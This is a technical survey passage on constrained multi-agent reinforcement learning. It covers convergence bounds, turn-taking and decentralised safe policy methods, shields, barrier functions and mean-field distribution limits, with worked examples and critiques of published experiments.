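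Together, these updates amount to one gradient step by the whole group, as in unconstrained potential games. The pull-back term preserves this equivalence because agent $i$'s part of it involves only agent $i$'s policy. All the agents see the same cost, so they switch between reward and cost at the same time.

Jordan and colleagues had to change an existing switching method because it would have tested the cost plus the squared distance, and that distance depends on everyone's policy, which no agent knows. Their version tests only the cost. This weakens the guarantee on the constraint, but the proof still holds.

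The inner loop ends by choosing at random among its later policies that passed the cost test. All the agents must choose their policies from the same step. Suppose two robots passed the test at 50% and 20% in one step, and at 20% and 50% in another. If they chose different steps, they could both end up at 50%, an unsafe combination that they never tested.

The proof shows that the outer policies eventually almost stop changing. The distance terms then nearly vanish, and the joint policy nearly satisfies the usual conditions for an optimum under the original constraint. These conditions imply that no agent can gain much by switching to another feasible policy while the others keep theirs fixed. The argument uses a Lagrange multiplier, but the agents never compute one, so the duality gap does not affect the result.

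### How much data the constraint costs

Jordan and colleagues compare their bound with earlier ones. The table gives the order of the number of samples needed for an equilibrium with permitted error $\epsilon$, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| | No constraint | Shared constraint | Extra factor at $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn at the same time | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | $\epsilon^{-7}$ (iProxCMPG) | 100 |
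| Agents take turns | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\epsilon^{-5}$ (CA-CMPG) | 100 |

Halving the error $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound for iProxCMPG by 128, compared with 32 for independent learning without a constraint. The extra factor at $\epsilon=0.1$ would be about 316 when compared with Mao and colleagues' better unconstrained bound, which has an exponent of 4.5.

These are all upper bounds, so they do not prove that a constraint must make learning this much harder. Jordan and colleagues call it an open question whether the gap can be narrowed, both for independent learners and for agents that take turns.

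In its analysis, iProxCMPG uses on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ outer steps, $\epsilon^{-3}$ inner steps per outer step, and $\epsilon^{-2}$ episodes per inner step. The first two factors multiply to $\epsilon^{-5}$, the same as the unconstrained bound. The remaining factor of $\epsilon^{-2}$ comes from the batches of episodes the agents need to measure the cost accurately enough to choose the right gradient. A method that tolerates a rougher cost estimate might therefore need much less data.

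Alatur and colleagues prove a bound of order $\epsilon^{-3}$, the same exponent as without constraints, for agents with a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. The exponent of 5 in the turn-taking comparison applies when the agents have no such simulator and must also stay safe while they explore. Each single-agent problem then takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples instead of $\epsilon^{-2}$. Part of that increase may come from the method of proof. Existing safe-exploration algorithms bounded only the total reward lost during learning, so Alatur and colleagues had to test each policy from such an algorithm over many runs to find the best one.

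Both of their bounds also grow as the slack $\zeta$ shrinks, where $\zeta$ is the slack that any agent can secure whatever the others do. With the simulator, the main term is proportional to $1/\zeta^2$, so halving $\zeta$ quadruples the data needed.

### How independent the agents are

The agents in iProxCMPG never exchange policies, actions or rewards, but they all see the same state and cost. They also run the same algorithm with the same schedule of steps, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge "may be seen as implicit coordination". At the end of each inner loop, they must all use the same random draw, which a shared random seed could supply.

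The most demanding requirement is that the agents start from a joint policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, with each agent knowing its own part. Some tasks have an obvious choice, such as neither robot entering the junction. If costs and dynamics separate by agent, each agent can find the policy that minimises its own cost. More generally, for a single limit, Alatur and colleagues suggest finding the joint policy with the lowest cost. Some deterministic policy achieves this minimum, so the agents can carry it out separately. But finding it requires planning over all joint actions, which independent learning is supposed to avoid. With more general constraints, the problem can be NP-hard even for two players, as Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*.

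The proof also needs a stronger form of Slater's condition. From any strictly safe policy, the group must be able to find another whose cost plus squared-distance term is below the limit by a fixed margin. This keeps the outer steps from getting stuck at the limit. The condition applies to the whole game, and the agents cannot easily check it from their own experience.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

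The guarantee for iProxCMPG covers the policies at the end of each outer step, and it limits their cost only in expectation over the sampled data and the random draw. A particular run can therefore produce a policy that exceeds the limit. The theorem also guarantees only that some outer policy, not necessarily the last, is close to an equilibrium.

The inner policies have no such guarantee, although the agents must play them to collect data. The agents start to reduce the cost only after they measure it above the threshold, and the tolerance $\delta_k$ is loosest at the start of each inner loop, so the group can exceed the limit while it is learning. CA-CMPG can avoid this by using a safe-exploration method for each agent's turn, provided that the learning agent always has a strictly safe policy to fall back on. Taking turns then keeps the group safe during learning, and it also has a lower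 exponent in the bounds above.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's newer method keeps every policy safe without turns, but only in a simpler setting. The agents play a one-shot game with a potential, and each one learns the exact value of the shared cost and the exact gradients of that cost and its own reward. If $x$ is the joint strategy, $u_i$ agent $i$'s reward and $C$ the shared cost, agent $i$ climbs

$$u_i(x)+\omega\log\big(d-C(x)\big),$$

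where $\omega$ is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls without limit as the slack $d-C(x)$ approaches zero, so its gradient pushes the agents away from the boundary. Everyone adds the same logarithm, so the game still has a potential.

The barrier alone would not stop a large simultaneous step from crossing the boundary. The method therefore caps the step size in proportion to the slack divided by the number of agents, similar to the equal shares in the power-supply example. At least half the slack remains after every step. Unlike iProxCMPG, the method needs no shared randomness, but it still needs a strictly safe start.

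Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium in $O(\epsilon^{-3})$ iterations. The best comparable result without constraints is $O(\epsilon^{-2})$, and iProxCMPG with exact gradients takes $O(\epsilon^{-4})$. In a simulated network, five players sharing links with limited capacity converged to an equilibrium without ever exceeding a link's capacity. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave noisy feedback and Markov games to future work, so their result does not improve the $\epsilon^{-7}$ bound.

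Staying safe throughout learning can also restrict which equilibria the agents find. In one of Jordan and Kamgarpour's examples, the feasible region has two separate pieces. In one piece, both agents choose a given action more than half the time, and in the other, both choose it less than half the time. Agents that never leave the feasible region cannot cross from one piece to the other, even if the other has a better equilibrium.

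### Factories and energy producers

Jordan and colleagues tested iProxCMPG on two games, each with 2, 4 and 8 agents, episodes of ten steps and ten runs per setting.

In the first, factories choose between clean production, which earns 2, and dirty production, which earns 4. If any factory chooses dirty, the next state is polluted and every factory pays a tax of 4 there. Clean production yields less output, so the constraint enforces a minimum level of total production by allowing an average of at most 12 clean choices per episode across all factories. Two factories can therefore choose clean 60% of the time, but eight only 15%. The potential levelled off in every case, and the factories approximately met the production requirement.

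Reaching an equilibrium is a weak test in this game. If all the factories always choose dirty production, they satisfy the constraint with slack. No factory can gain by switching to clean production alone, because the others keep the state polluted and the switch only lowers its own profit. This policy is therefore both a valid safe starting point and a constrained Nash equilibrium, even though every factory earns nothing after the first step.

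In the second game, small electricity producers each sell between 0 and 4 units per step. Demand varies among five levels, and a producer's profit falls as the others sell more. Together they may sell an average of at most 16 units per episode. The producers again converged and kept to the limit on average.

The runs used a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem. The agents kept the last inner policy instead of drawing one at random, and they set the tolerance $\delta_k$ to zero. Their outer step size was 0.1, whereas the theorem would require about 0.00007 for two factories. Training still took 400,000 episodes for two factories, a million for eight, and between 120,000 and 240,000 for the energy producers. The experiments show that the approach can work on small games, but they don't test the guarantee or compare the method with others.

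### Private costs and private limits

The switching rule works only if all the agents agree on whether the limit holds. Suppose robot 1 at the junction has a collision probability limit of 10%, but robot 2 has a limit of 5%. If the probability were 7%, robot 2 would try to reduce the risk while robot 1 tried to enter more often. Their updates would no longer add up to a step on a common objective, so the proof would not apply.

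If the agents share one cost and can tell each other their limits, they can all adopt the strictest limit, provided that some policy satisfies it. This does not work if each agent has its own cost, because an agent cannot tell from its own cost whether another agent's limit is met. Jordan and colleagues leave that case open. They also leave open a milder version in which the private costs have a common potential, because the agents would still need to know that potential to run the test.

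Private limits can even rule out an equilibrium. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove this with a game that can be pictured as two robots meeting at a junction. Each robot does best by yielding as rarely as possible, but its own limit requires the other robot to yield at least half the time. Both limits therefore hold only if both robots yield at least half the time. Either robot can then gain by yielding less, and this doesn't break its own limit. So no feasible policy is an equilibrium if a robot that switches has to respect only its own limit. If it had to respect both limits, it would be an equilibrium for each robot to yield half the time.

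Later work on private limits has made the agents less independent. In *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025), each agent has its own cost and limit, and the agents cooperate to maximise their average reward. They exchange policy parameters and Lagrange multipliers with their neighbours. The paper proves that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, up to an error that depends on how far each agent looks across the network. Such a point need not be a constrained Nash equilibrium.

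## Coordination as a remedy: taking turns, talking to neighbours and filtering actions

The convergence proofs for CA-CMPG and iProxCMPG cover finite games in which all agents can check the same limit. For neural-network policies and private limits, researchers have mostly added more coordination. If agents take turns to update, two of them cannot use the same slack in a constraint. If they exchange messages, each can judge effects that it cannot see alone. A filter can block unsafe actions before agents take them, which protects the group while it is learning.

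### Small steps in turn

Gu, Kuba and colleagues call their turn-taking method multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO). The agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. In every round, they collect a batch of experience together, then use it to update their policies one after another in random order. Every agent can make a small policy update in each round, whereas in CA-CMPG only one agent switches policy.

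The order matters because of an identity for the advantage, which measures how much better a joint action is than the team's usual behaviour:

$$A(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A_h(s,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1},a_h).$$

Each term on the right is the extra gain from agent $h$'s action, given the actions of the agents before it. When both agents in the two-by-two game switch from action 1 to action 2, the first switch lowers the reward by 1 and the second raises it by 2, which gives the correct total of 1. But the first agent still has no reason to switch, so both agents can stay stuck on action 1 even though taking turns corrects the sum.

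The same ordering protects the other agents' limits. MACPO measures the size of a policy change by $D$, the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any state. This is zero if nothing changes. When agent $h$'s turn comes, its step must satisfy

$$D_h\le\frac{d_i-J_i-\nu_i\sum_{u<h}D_u}{\nu_i}$$

for every agent $i$ that has yet to update. The numerator is agent $i$'s slack minus the amount that earlier steps may already have used. For agents that have already updated, the rule also subtracts the estimated effect of their own change. The constant is $\nu_i=4\gamma A^{\max}_i/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A^{\max}_i$ is the largest effect that one action of agent $i$ can have on its own expected cost.

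Suppose three agents have costs of 8, 9 and 6, each with a limit of 10, and $A^{\max}_i=1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\nu_i$ is 360. If agent 1 goes first, agent 2's slack of 1 limits agent 1's step to $D=1/360$, which is enough to move an action's probability from 50% to about 54%. If agent 1 uses all of that slack and agent 3 goes next, agent 3 cannot move at all in that round, whereas simultaneous learners would each be limited to a share of the slack. With $\gamma=0.99$, agent 1 could move the probability only from 50% to 50.4%.

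Gu, Kuba and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence is feasible and that reward never falls. The proof relies on exact advantages, a feasible starting policy and the cost bound described earlier, but that bound fails when an agent's risk depends on what others do. One repair could be to treat each cost the way MACPO already treats the reward, by estimating how each agent's step affects every other agent's cost. Each agent would then need estimates of all the costs, including those that are now private.

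### What the neural-network versions lose

The practical version of MACPO drops much of this protection. It averages the policy change over visited states instead of taking the largest one, and replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations. More importantly, the step limit becomes a fixed number that does not depend on any agent's slack, and each agent checks only its own estimated cost, so no agent has to leave slack for the others. If an agent's approximate step is infeasible, the agent takes a step that only reduces its cost.

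Zheng and colleagues note that these updates do not guarantee that every trajectory meets the constraint. The exact algorithm would not guarantee this either, because it limits only expected cost.

MAPPO-Lagrangian, from the same paper as MACPO, weakens the guarantee further. Agents still update in turn, but each subtracts a cost term, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the advantage and maximises PPO's clipped objective. The published pseudocode resets the multipliers to zero in every round. The experiments used five gradient steps per round, which Gu, Kuba and colleagues say can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training.

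They tested both methods on simulated robots whose joints they divided among the agents, such as a four-legged "ant" with four agents controlling two joints each. The robots had to avoid walls and other hazards. Both methods started from unsafe policies and brought costs to zero or almost zero. Independent PPO, MAPPO and HAPPO (a turn-taking method with no constraints) largely violated the limits. The two safe methods often earned more reward than independent PPO but never more than HAPPO.

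This comparison does not show that taking turns was necessary. Independent PPO ignored the costs, so it would have been unsafe even in a task where coordination made no difference. A fairer baseline would have been independent PPO with a Lagrange multiplier for each agent, which the paper did not include.

TRIDENT, a later turn-taking method by Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), had 76.3% fewer violations during training than MACPO on tasks that included managing junctions and coordinating drones. Its bound on total violation grows with the square root of the number of iterations, so the average violation per iteration shrinks, but the bound does not rule out unsafe policies during training.

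### Averaging with neighbours

Agents that take turns need someone to set the order, and MACPO also trains a central critic. Safe Dec-PG, the algorithm Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither. Its agents update at the same time and communicate only with their neighbours on a network.

Each agent keeps its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters of the whole team's policy, and a running estimate $g_i$ of the team's average gradient. In each round it updates

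$$\theta_i\leftarrow\sum_jW_{ij}\theta_j+\beta g_i,\qquad g_i\leftarrow\sum_jW_{ij}g_j+\big(\text{agent }i\text{'s new gradient}-\text{its old one}\big).$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is positive only if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours or the same agent, and the weights in every row and column add up to 1. The sums are the consensus step, in which each agent replaces its copy with a weighted average of nearby copies. The correction in the second update keeps the average of all the $g_i$ equal to the average of the agents' latest gradients.

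Suppose three agents stand in a line and their copies of one parameter are 0, 0.3 and 0.9. In each round, every agent replaces its copy with a weighted average, giving each neighbour's copy a weight of one third and its own copy the remaining weight. Ignoring gradient updates, the copies become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 after one round and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 after two. The mean stays at 0.4 and the spread shrinks by a third each round. Agreement takes much longer in long lines. With thirty agents, the slowest-fading component of the disagreement takes about 190 rounds to halve.

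Each agent also adjusts a multiplier for its own limit, using only its own cost. Rewards, costs and limits therefore stay private, but neighbours exchange policy parameters, and every agent must observe the full state and everyone's actions.

Safe Dec-PG reaches an approximate stationary point, where small changes no longer help, in order $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations. The full guarantee uses order $\epsilon^{-2}$ episodes per iteration, or order $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes in total. The error measure includes constraint violations, so a small error means the constraints nearly hold, as long as the multipliers stay below the proof's upper bound. But a stationary point may not be the best feasible policy or an equilibrium.

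In the main experiment, five agents travelled to separate landmarks while keeping their distance from one another. Safe Dec-PG kept them much further apart than a decentralised method without constraints did, and earned a similar task reward. The comparison did not include an independent learner.

### Looking only a few links away

In a large network, sending every agent's state to every other agent is impractical. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses truncation, which lets each agent use information only from agents within $\kappa$ links. An agent's exact gradient depends on the whole group's values, adjusted by the constraint multipliers, so truncation introduces an error that is small only if distant agents have little influence.

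To make this precise, let $M_{ij}$ be the most that agent $j$'s state and action can change the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state. The method assumes that, for some $\omega>0$,

$$\max_i\sum_je^{\omega\,\mathrm{dist}(i,j)}M_{ij}\le\chi<\frac{2}{\gamma},$$

where $\mathrm{dist}(i,j)$ is the number of links between the two agents. The exponential weight means that influence must fade quickly with distance. Radio interference may behave this way. A traffic jam that spreads from junction to junction might not.

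The policies must also depend less and less on distant agents. If states beyond $\kappa$ links can change an agent's action probabilities by at most $c\phi^\kappa$, with $\phi<1$, then ignoring those states changes each agent's discounted visits by at most

$$\frac{n\,c\,\phi^\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With 100 agents, $c=1$, $\phi=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is $10{,}000/2^\kappa$. Two sets of discounted visits can differ by at most 20 here, so the bound is uninformative for $\kappa$ below 9. On a ten-by-ten grid, an agent near the middle can reach almost every other agent within nine links. The formula therefore shows how fast the error falls but does not justify a small neighbourhood in a group of this size.

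The table of values grows exponentially with the number of agents in a neighbourhood. On a square grid, an agent and its neighbours number 5 within one link, 13 within two and 25 within three. If each agent has ten combinations of state and action, a full table needs $10^5$, $10^{13}$ or $10^{25}$ entries, respectively. Truncation is used because it stops the table from growing with the total population, but a neural network still has to replace the table for all but the smallest neighbourhoods.

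With sampled data, the algorithm of Ying and colleagues approaches a stationary point using order $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors and a truncation error that shrinks exponentially with $\kappa$. Its safety constraints apply to each agent's own states and actions. They can limit a phone's energy use, for example, but they can't require a whole radio network to stay connected, because that can depend on links far outside an agent's neighbourhood.

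In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) combine truncation with taking turns. They prove that sequential updates can still improve the reward and satisfy the limits when each policy uses only information from within $\kappa$ links, given two assumptions about how agents' influence on each other fades with distance. Their practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, replaces the exact updates with a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

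Zhang, Li and colleagues found that Scal-MAPPO-L with $\kappa\ge3$ approached or beat MAPPO-Lagrangian on some of the simulated-robot tasks, including the ant with four agents. But in any connected team of four, a three-link neighbourhood contains the whole team, so the ant result provides little evidence about how well the method works with only local information.

### Keeping multipliers local

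Ying and colleagues' method requires every agent to know all the multipliers. In *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025), agents instead estimate one another's multipliers and policy parameters by repeatedly averaging their estimates with their neighbours'.

An agent's policy here also depends on the states and parameters of agents within $\kappa_p$ links. To estimate its policy gradient, the agent needs states and actions from within $2\kappa_p$ links, and rewards and costs from within $\kappa+2\kappa_p$ links. The gradient error is of order $\gamma^{(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p}$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa_p=1$, halving this error requires increasing $\kappa$ by about seven links.

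The paper tests the method on 25 transmitters in a five-by-five grid. Each may transmit only about 36% of the time on average, and a transmission fails if another agent uses the same access point. All methods began above the transmission limit. The new method was the first to fall below it and achieved a higher reward than either MAPPO-Lagrangian or the method of Ying and colleagues. It used $\kappa=\kappa_p=1$, so each agent received rewards and costs from up to three links away. Diagonal neighbours count as linked, so even a corner agent received this information from 16 of the 25 agents, including itself. The experiment did not include independent learners as a baseline.

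The method's proof shows only that the policy parameters converge. The paper states that the resulting policy may still break the limits and leaves a guarantee on violations to future work, so the evidence for safety comes from the simulation.

### Sharing forecasts of danger

In *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), agents warn each other while they act, for example that one robot is about to cross another's path. Each agent predicts whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, it posts a message on a shared board with a summary of its position, its intended movement, the risk and a signal about whether it will yield. Other agents read up to three messages before choosing their actions. The method still trains central critics and a Lagrange multiplier.

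The experiments included four tasks in which several agents control the joints of one robot that must run without exceeding a safety limit. The table gives the final reward followed by the final cost, with a cost budget of 25 and averages over three runs:

| Robot and number of agents | MAPPO (ignores costs) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 2 | 3,068 / 667 | 657 / 0.5 | 1,882 / 1.1 | 2,018 / 15.2 |
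| Ant, 2 | 1,386 / 286 | 378 / 0.5 | 1,038 / 1.4 | 1,330 / 13.8 |
| Ant, 4 | 1,486 / 342 | 459 / 1.5 | 1,253 / 1.5 | 1,308 / 11.3 |
| Half-cheetah, 6 | 3,381 / 806 | 1,159 / 25.3 | 1,754 / 2.2 | 1,829 / 8.9 |

MACPO has the stronger theory, but MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 1.5 to 2.9 times as much reward and always stayed within the cost limit, which MACPO slightly exceeded with six agents. Co2PO earned 4% to 28% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, perhaps partly because it came closer to the cost limit.

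Co2PO was much less safe than MAPPO-Lagrangian during training. Its cost peaked at five to six times the budget, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian's never went above 4. Patel and Truong accept early violations in exchange for faster learning, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

In ablation tests, removing Co2PO's shared board lowered its best reward within budget from 2,054 to 1,907 on the two-agent half-cheetah and from 1,468 to 1,365 on the four-agent ant. MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 1,904 and 1,374 on the same measure, so communication seems to account for nearly all of Co2PO's advantage on these tasks. On the ant, keeping the board without training the agents to predict danger was worse than removing the board. The messages were badly timed, the score fell to 566, and the final cost exceeded the budget.

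The same paper includes a harder test, in which separate robots move through a shared space to reach goals. On the two versions with hazards, every method exceeded the budget in every evaluation, even with warnings, and final costs were between 47 and 87. These tasks are closer to the collision problems that motivate safe multi-agent learning.

### Shields

In all the methods so far, agents learn about danger at least partly by experiencing it. A shield instead checks each proposed action against a model and replaces any that could make the group unsafe.

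Designers write down a safety rule and a coarse model of which states each joint action can lead to. An algorithm then starts with all the states that satisfy the rule. It removes any state from which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. The group can stay safe forever from any state that remains. The shield permits only actions that keep the group in these states, so it works from the first step of training, whatever the learning algorithm does.

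*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly et al., 2021) extended shielding to groups of agents. Its central shield checks the joint action of all the agents, which limits it to small teams because the number of joint states grows so quickly. For example, ten robots on a map of 25 cells have about $10^{14}$ joint positions. The factored version splits the state space and gives each part its own shield, which monitors only the agents there. A region of nine cells with three robots has at most 729 joint positions. Both versions kept agents safe during learning in the experiments, and the factored one scaled to more agents, but a factored shield may block some safe actions because it monitors only part of the group.

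Both versions need a monitor that receives several agents' proposed actions before the agents take them. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into individual ones that need no communication. Every combination of individually permitted actions must then be safe. At the junction, a central shield can let either robot enter as long as the other waits. Separate shields cannot give both robots that choice, since both might enter, so they must fix the order in advance, for example by giving robot 1 priority in this state and always making robot 2 wait.

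If robot 1 always enters, the two robots make one entry per round between them and never collide. Under the earlier 10% collision limit, they could average at most 1.1 entries per round. Ruling out collisions therefore loses only 0.1 entries per round here, but the loss is larger if robot 1 often has no reason to enter, because robot 2 must wait anyway. Melcer and colleagues found in experiments that agents with separate shields performed about as well as agents with a central one.

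### Barrier functions

Shields suit problems with a manageable list of states. For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a barrier function $b(s)$, which is nonnegative only in states they consider safe. A common rule for discrete time steps is

$$b(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,b(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

The safety margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step, so it never becomes negative. Suppose two drones must stay 1 metre apart, the margin $b$ is their distance minus 1, and $\alpha=0.2$. At a distance of 3 metres, the margin is 2 metres and may shrink by 0.4 metres in the next step. If both drones are approaching, each can safely move half of that, 0.2 metres, towards the other. A filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice among those that satisfy the rule.

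The rule works only if there is always an available action that satisfies it. A drone flying at 4 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from a stationary drone and cannot turn, it will hit that drone, even though $b$ is still positive. A valid barrier function must therefore include speed as well as distance, and finding one for a large group is difficult. Gu, Kuba and colleagues point out that barrier methods for robots often depend on specific assumptions about the state space and the dynamics.

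*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So, Black and Fan, 2025) presents a method that instead learns the barrier function together with the policy. It uses a graph neural network, which can process any number of neighbours, and does not need the equations of motion. In the paper's simulations, the method matched the task performance of baselines that ignored safety and the safety rates of the most cautious baselines. But a learned barrier function can be wrong in states that training did not cover, so the method does not provide the certainty of a shield.

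| Method | What designers must supply | What agents need while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield | A safety rule and a model of joint behaviour | A monitor that sees every agent's state and proposed action |
| Factored shield | The same, and a way to split the state space | A monitor for each part, and a handover when agents cross between parts |
| Decentralised shields | A central shield to split | Their own shields, with no messages |
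| Hand-built barrier function | Equations of motion and a proof that the function is valid | The states of nearby agents |
| Discrete graph barrier method | A measure of safety and a simulator for training | Observations of nearby agents |

### Limits that must hold at every step

Learning methods can also aim for safety at every step without a filter, but an ordinary Lagrange multiplier works badly for this. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the measured violation is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Collisions during exploration therefore keep pushing it up. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues) reports that training is unstable with existing methods when safety means zero violation.

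They replace the multiplier with a budget $z$ for the task cost, such as the time a job takes. Let $T(\pi)$ be that cost and $H(\pi)$ the worst violation at any step, with $H\le0$ meaning safe. The epigraph form of the problem is

$$\min_z\;z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_\pi\max\big(H(\pi),\,T(\pi)-z\big)\le0.$$

Suppose one plan takes 10 seconds but violates the safety constraint, with $H=0.2$, and another takes 14 seconds and is safe, with $H=-0.5$. With a budget of $z=12$, the first plan is unsafe and the second is too slow, so neither brings the maximum of $H$ and time minus budget down to zero. The smallest budget that works is $z=14$, which the second plan meets. For any fixed budget, the inner problem has no constraint and no Lagrange multiplier that can grow without limit. The team trains centrally, and each agent can then choose its budget and act separately.

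Some states remain a difficulty because no action can prevent a safety violation, as with the drone that cannot stop in time. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning With Convergence To Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, criticise earlier methods for overlooking such states. Their method learns which states allow the group to stay safe, and a policy that earns reward within those states. In the exact version, the agents' safety policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can make the group safer by changing only its own policy.

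Such an equilibrium can still miss a safe joint policy. Suppose two robots are pushing a heavy load towards an edge and can stop it only if both brake. If neither brakes, neither can prevent the fall by changing its own action, so the agents may treat the fall as unavoidable even though they could prevent it together. The neural-network version adds approximation error, so its safety also depends on how well training covered the states the agents encounter.

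## Keeping a population's distribution within safe limits

A city might allow no more than 40% of its delivery robots in the centre at once, or require a taxi company to keep some cars in quieter districts. Such limits apply to the population's distribution $\mu_t$, not to any one agent's behaviour. In mean-field control, a planner can check in advance whether a policy meets them, because the starting distribution and the policy determine every later distribution if there are no shared shocks. The planner can also divide a large population without coordinating the agents, since their independent random choices split it in predictable proportions. These limits are much harder to enforce when agents choose their own policies.

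### A total budget or a limit at every step

Mondal and colleagues limit the population's total discounted cost, so a high cost at some steps can be offset by a low cost at others. Suppose the cost at each step is the fraction of robots in the centre, and $\gamma=0.9$. Keeping 40% of them there forever gives a total of $0.4/(1-0.9)=4$. But a limit of 4 would also let the whole population spend the first four steps in the centre, for a total of 3.44, if it then stayed away. That may be acceptable for pollution or electricity use, but not for a bridge with a weight limit.

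Jusup and colleagues instead require

$$h(\mu_t)\ge C\quad\text{at every step } t.$$

The safety function $h$ assigns a number to each distribution, and $C$ is the lowest acceptable value. The starting distribution must be safe, because the method does not repair an unsafe one.

The main example of a safety function is entropy, $H(\mu)=-\sum_s\mu(s)\log\mu(s)$, which is highest when the population is evenly spread. With five zones, the maximum is $\log5\approx1.61$. If entropy must stay above 95% of the maximum, no zone can hold more than about 37% of the population. If it must stay above only 50%, one zone can hold up to about 79%. Designers can also limit how far the distribution moves from a reference distribution, or give some places more weight than others.

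An entropy floor limits crowding but does not guarantee that any particular place will be occupied. On a map of 625 cells, a fleet spread evenly over 238 of them has 85% of the maximum entropy, even though the other 387 are empty. Requiring a car in every district would need a separate limit for each district.

### Planning with an uncertain model

If a central controller knows how agents move, it can search directly for the best policy that keeps the distribution safe. Safe-M³-UCRL, an algorithm by Jusup and colleagues, is for a controller that has to learn this from experience. After each episode, the controller uses the results to improve its model before computing the next policy.

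The algorithm uses the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, to measure how wrong a predicted distribution might be. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share of the population moved times the distance it moves. If 10% of a fleet is 2 km from where the model predicted and the rest is where predicted, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.2 km. The method assumes that $h$ changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of this distance.

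The model predicts an agent's next state with some uncertainty $\sigma$. The guarantee assumes that, random noise aside, the true next state is within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction with high probability. Even then, small errors add up. Agents that end up in slightly different places face different surroundings, choose different actions and move further from the prediction. After $t$ steps, the predicted distribution $\tilde\mu_t$ and the true one satisfy

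$$W_1(\tilde\mu_t,\mu_t)\le e_t=2\beta\,t\,\bar L^{\,t-1}\sigma_{\max},\qquad \bar L=1+2(1+L_\pi)(L_f+2\beta L_\sigma),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty anywhere in the model. The constants $L_f$, $L_\pi$ and $L_\sigma$ limit how sharply the next state, the policy and the uncertainty respond to changes in their inputs.

The true value of $h$ can be at most $L_he_t$ below the predicted one. The algorithm therefore plans with a tighter limit,

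$$h(\tilde\mu_t)\ge C+L_he_t.$$

If the predicted distribution meets this limit, the real one meets the original limit. The margin $L_he_t$ shrinks as the model improves.

The search for a policy is cautious about safety but optimistic about reward. Suppose the model predicts that an order will move a taxi 500 metres, give or take 100. The search can assume whichever distance from 400 to 600 metres would let the fleet earn the most. It does this by optimising, alongside the policy, a second function whose values between −1 and 1 select a point within each range of uncertainty. The agents receive only the policy. If the optimistic assumption is right, they earn a high reward, and if it is wrong, the episode provides data that corrects it. The margin is meant to keep the population safe in the meantime.

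To enforce the tighter limit, the algorithm adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward at each step, much as Jordan and Kamgarpour do for small groups:

$$r_t+\omega\log\big(h(\tilde\mu_{t+1})-C-L_he_{t+1}\big).$$

The weight $\omega$ determines how strongly the barrier pushes the population away from the tighter limit.

### When the margin rules out every policy

Early in learning, the margin can be too large for any distribution to satisfy. In the five-zone example, the 95% entropy floor is about 1.53 and the maximum is 1.61, so the margin can be at most 0.08. If $L_h=1$ and the prediction may be off by 0.05, the planner must aim for an entropy of at least 1.58, which is possible. If the prediction may be off by 0.1, the planner must aim for at least 1.63, which is above the maximum.

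The model improves only when agents move, so the planner can't solve this by waiting. It needs data from a simulator or from a policy already known to be safe, or it must accept a lower floor at first. The guarantee of Safe-M³-UCRL applies only when some policy meets the tighter limit. It also doesn't cover the initial data, which in the swarm experiment came from a randomly initialised policy.

### A swarm and a taxi fleet

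In that experiment, an infinite population moves around a ring for 100 steps. Some positions earn much more than others, so without a limit the best policy crowds the agents together. Jusup and colleagues required the distribution's entropy to stay above 95% of its maximum and ran the algorithm ten times. Performance varied widely at first, but after about 50 episodes every run had approached the solution for known dynamics. The learned policy met the entropy limit at every step.

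An earlier version of the algorithm, which only subtracted a penalty for crowding from the reward, did not stay above that floor. Its results resembled those with a floor of 50%. A floor lets designers choose the acceptable level of crowding directly, instead of finding the right penalty weight by trial and error.

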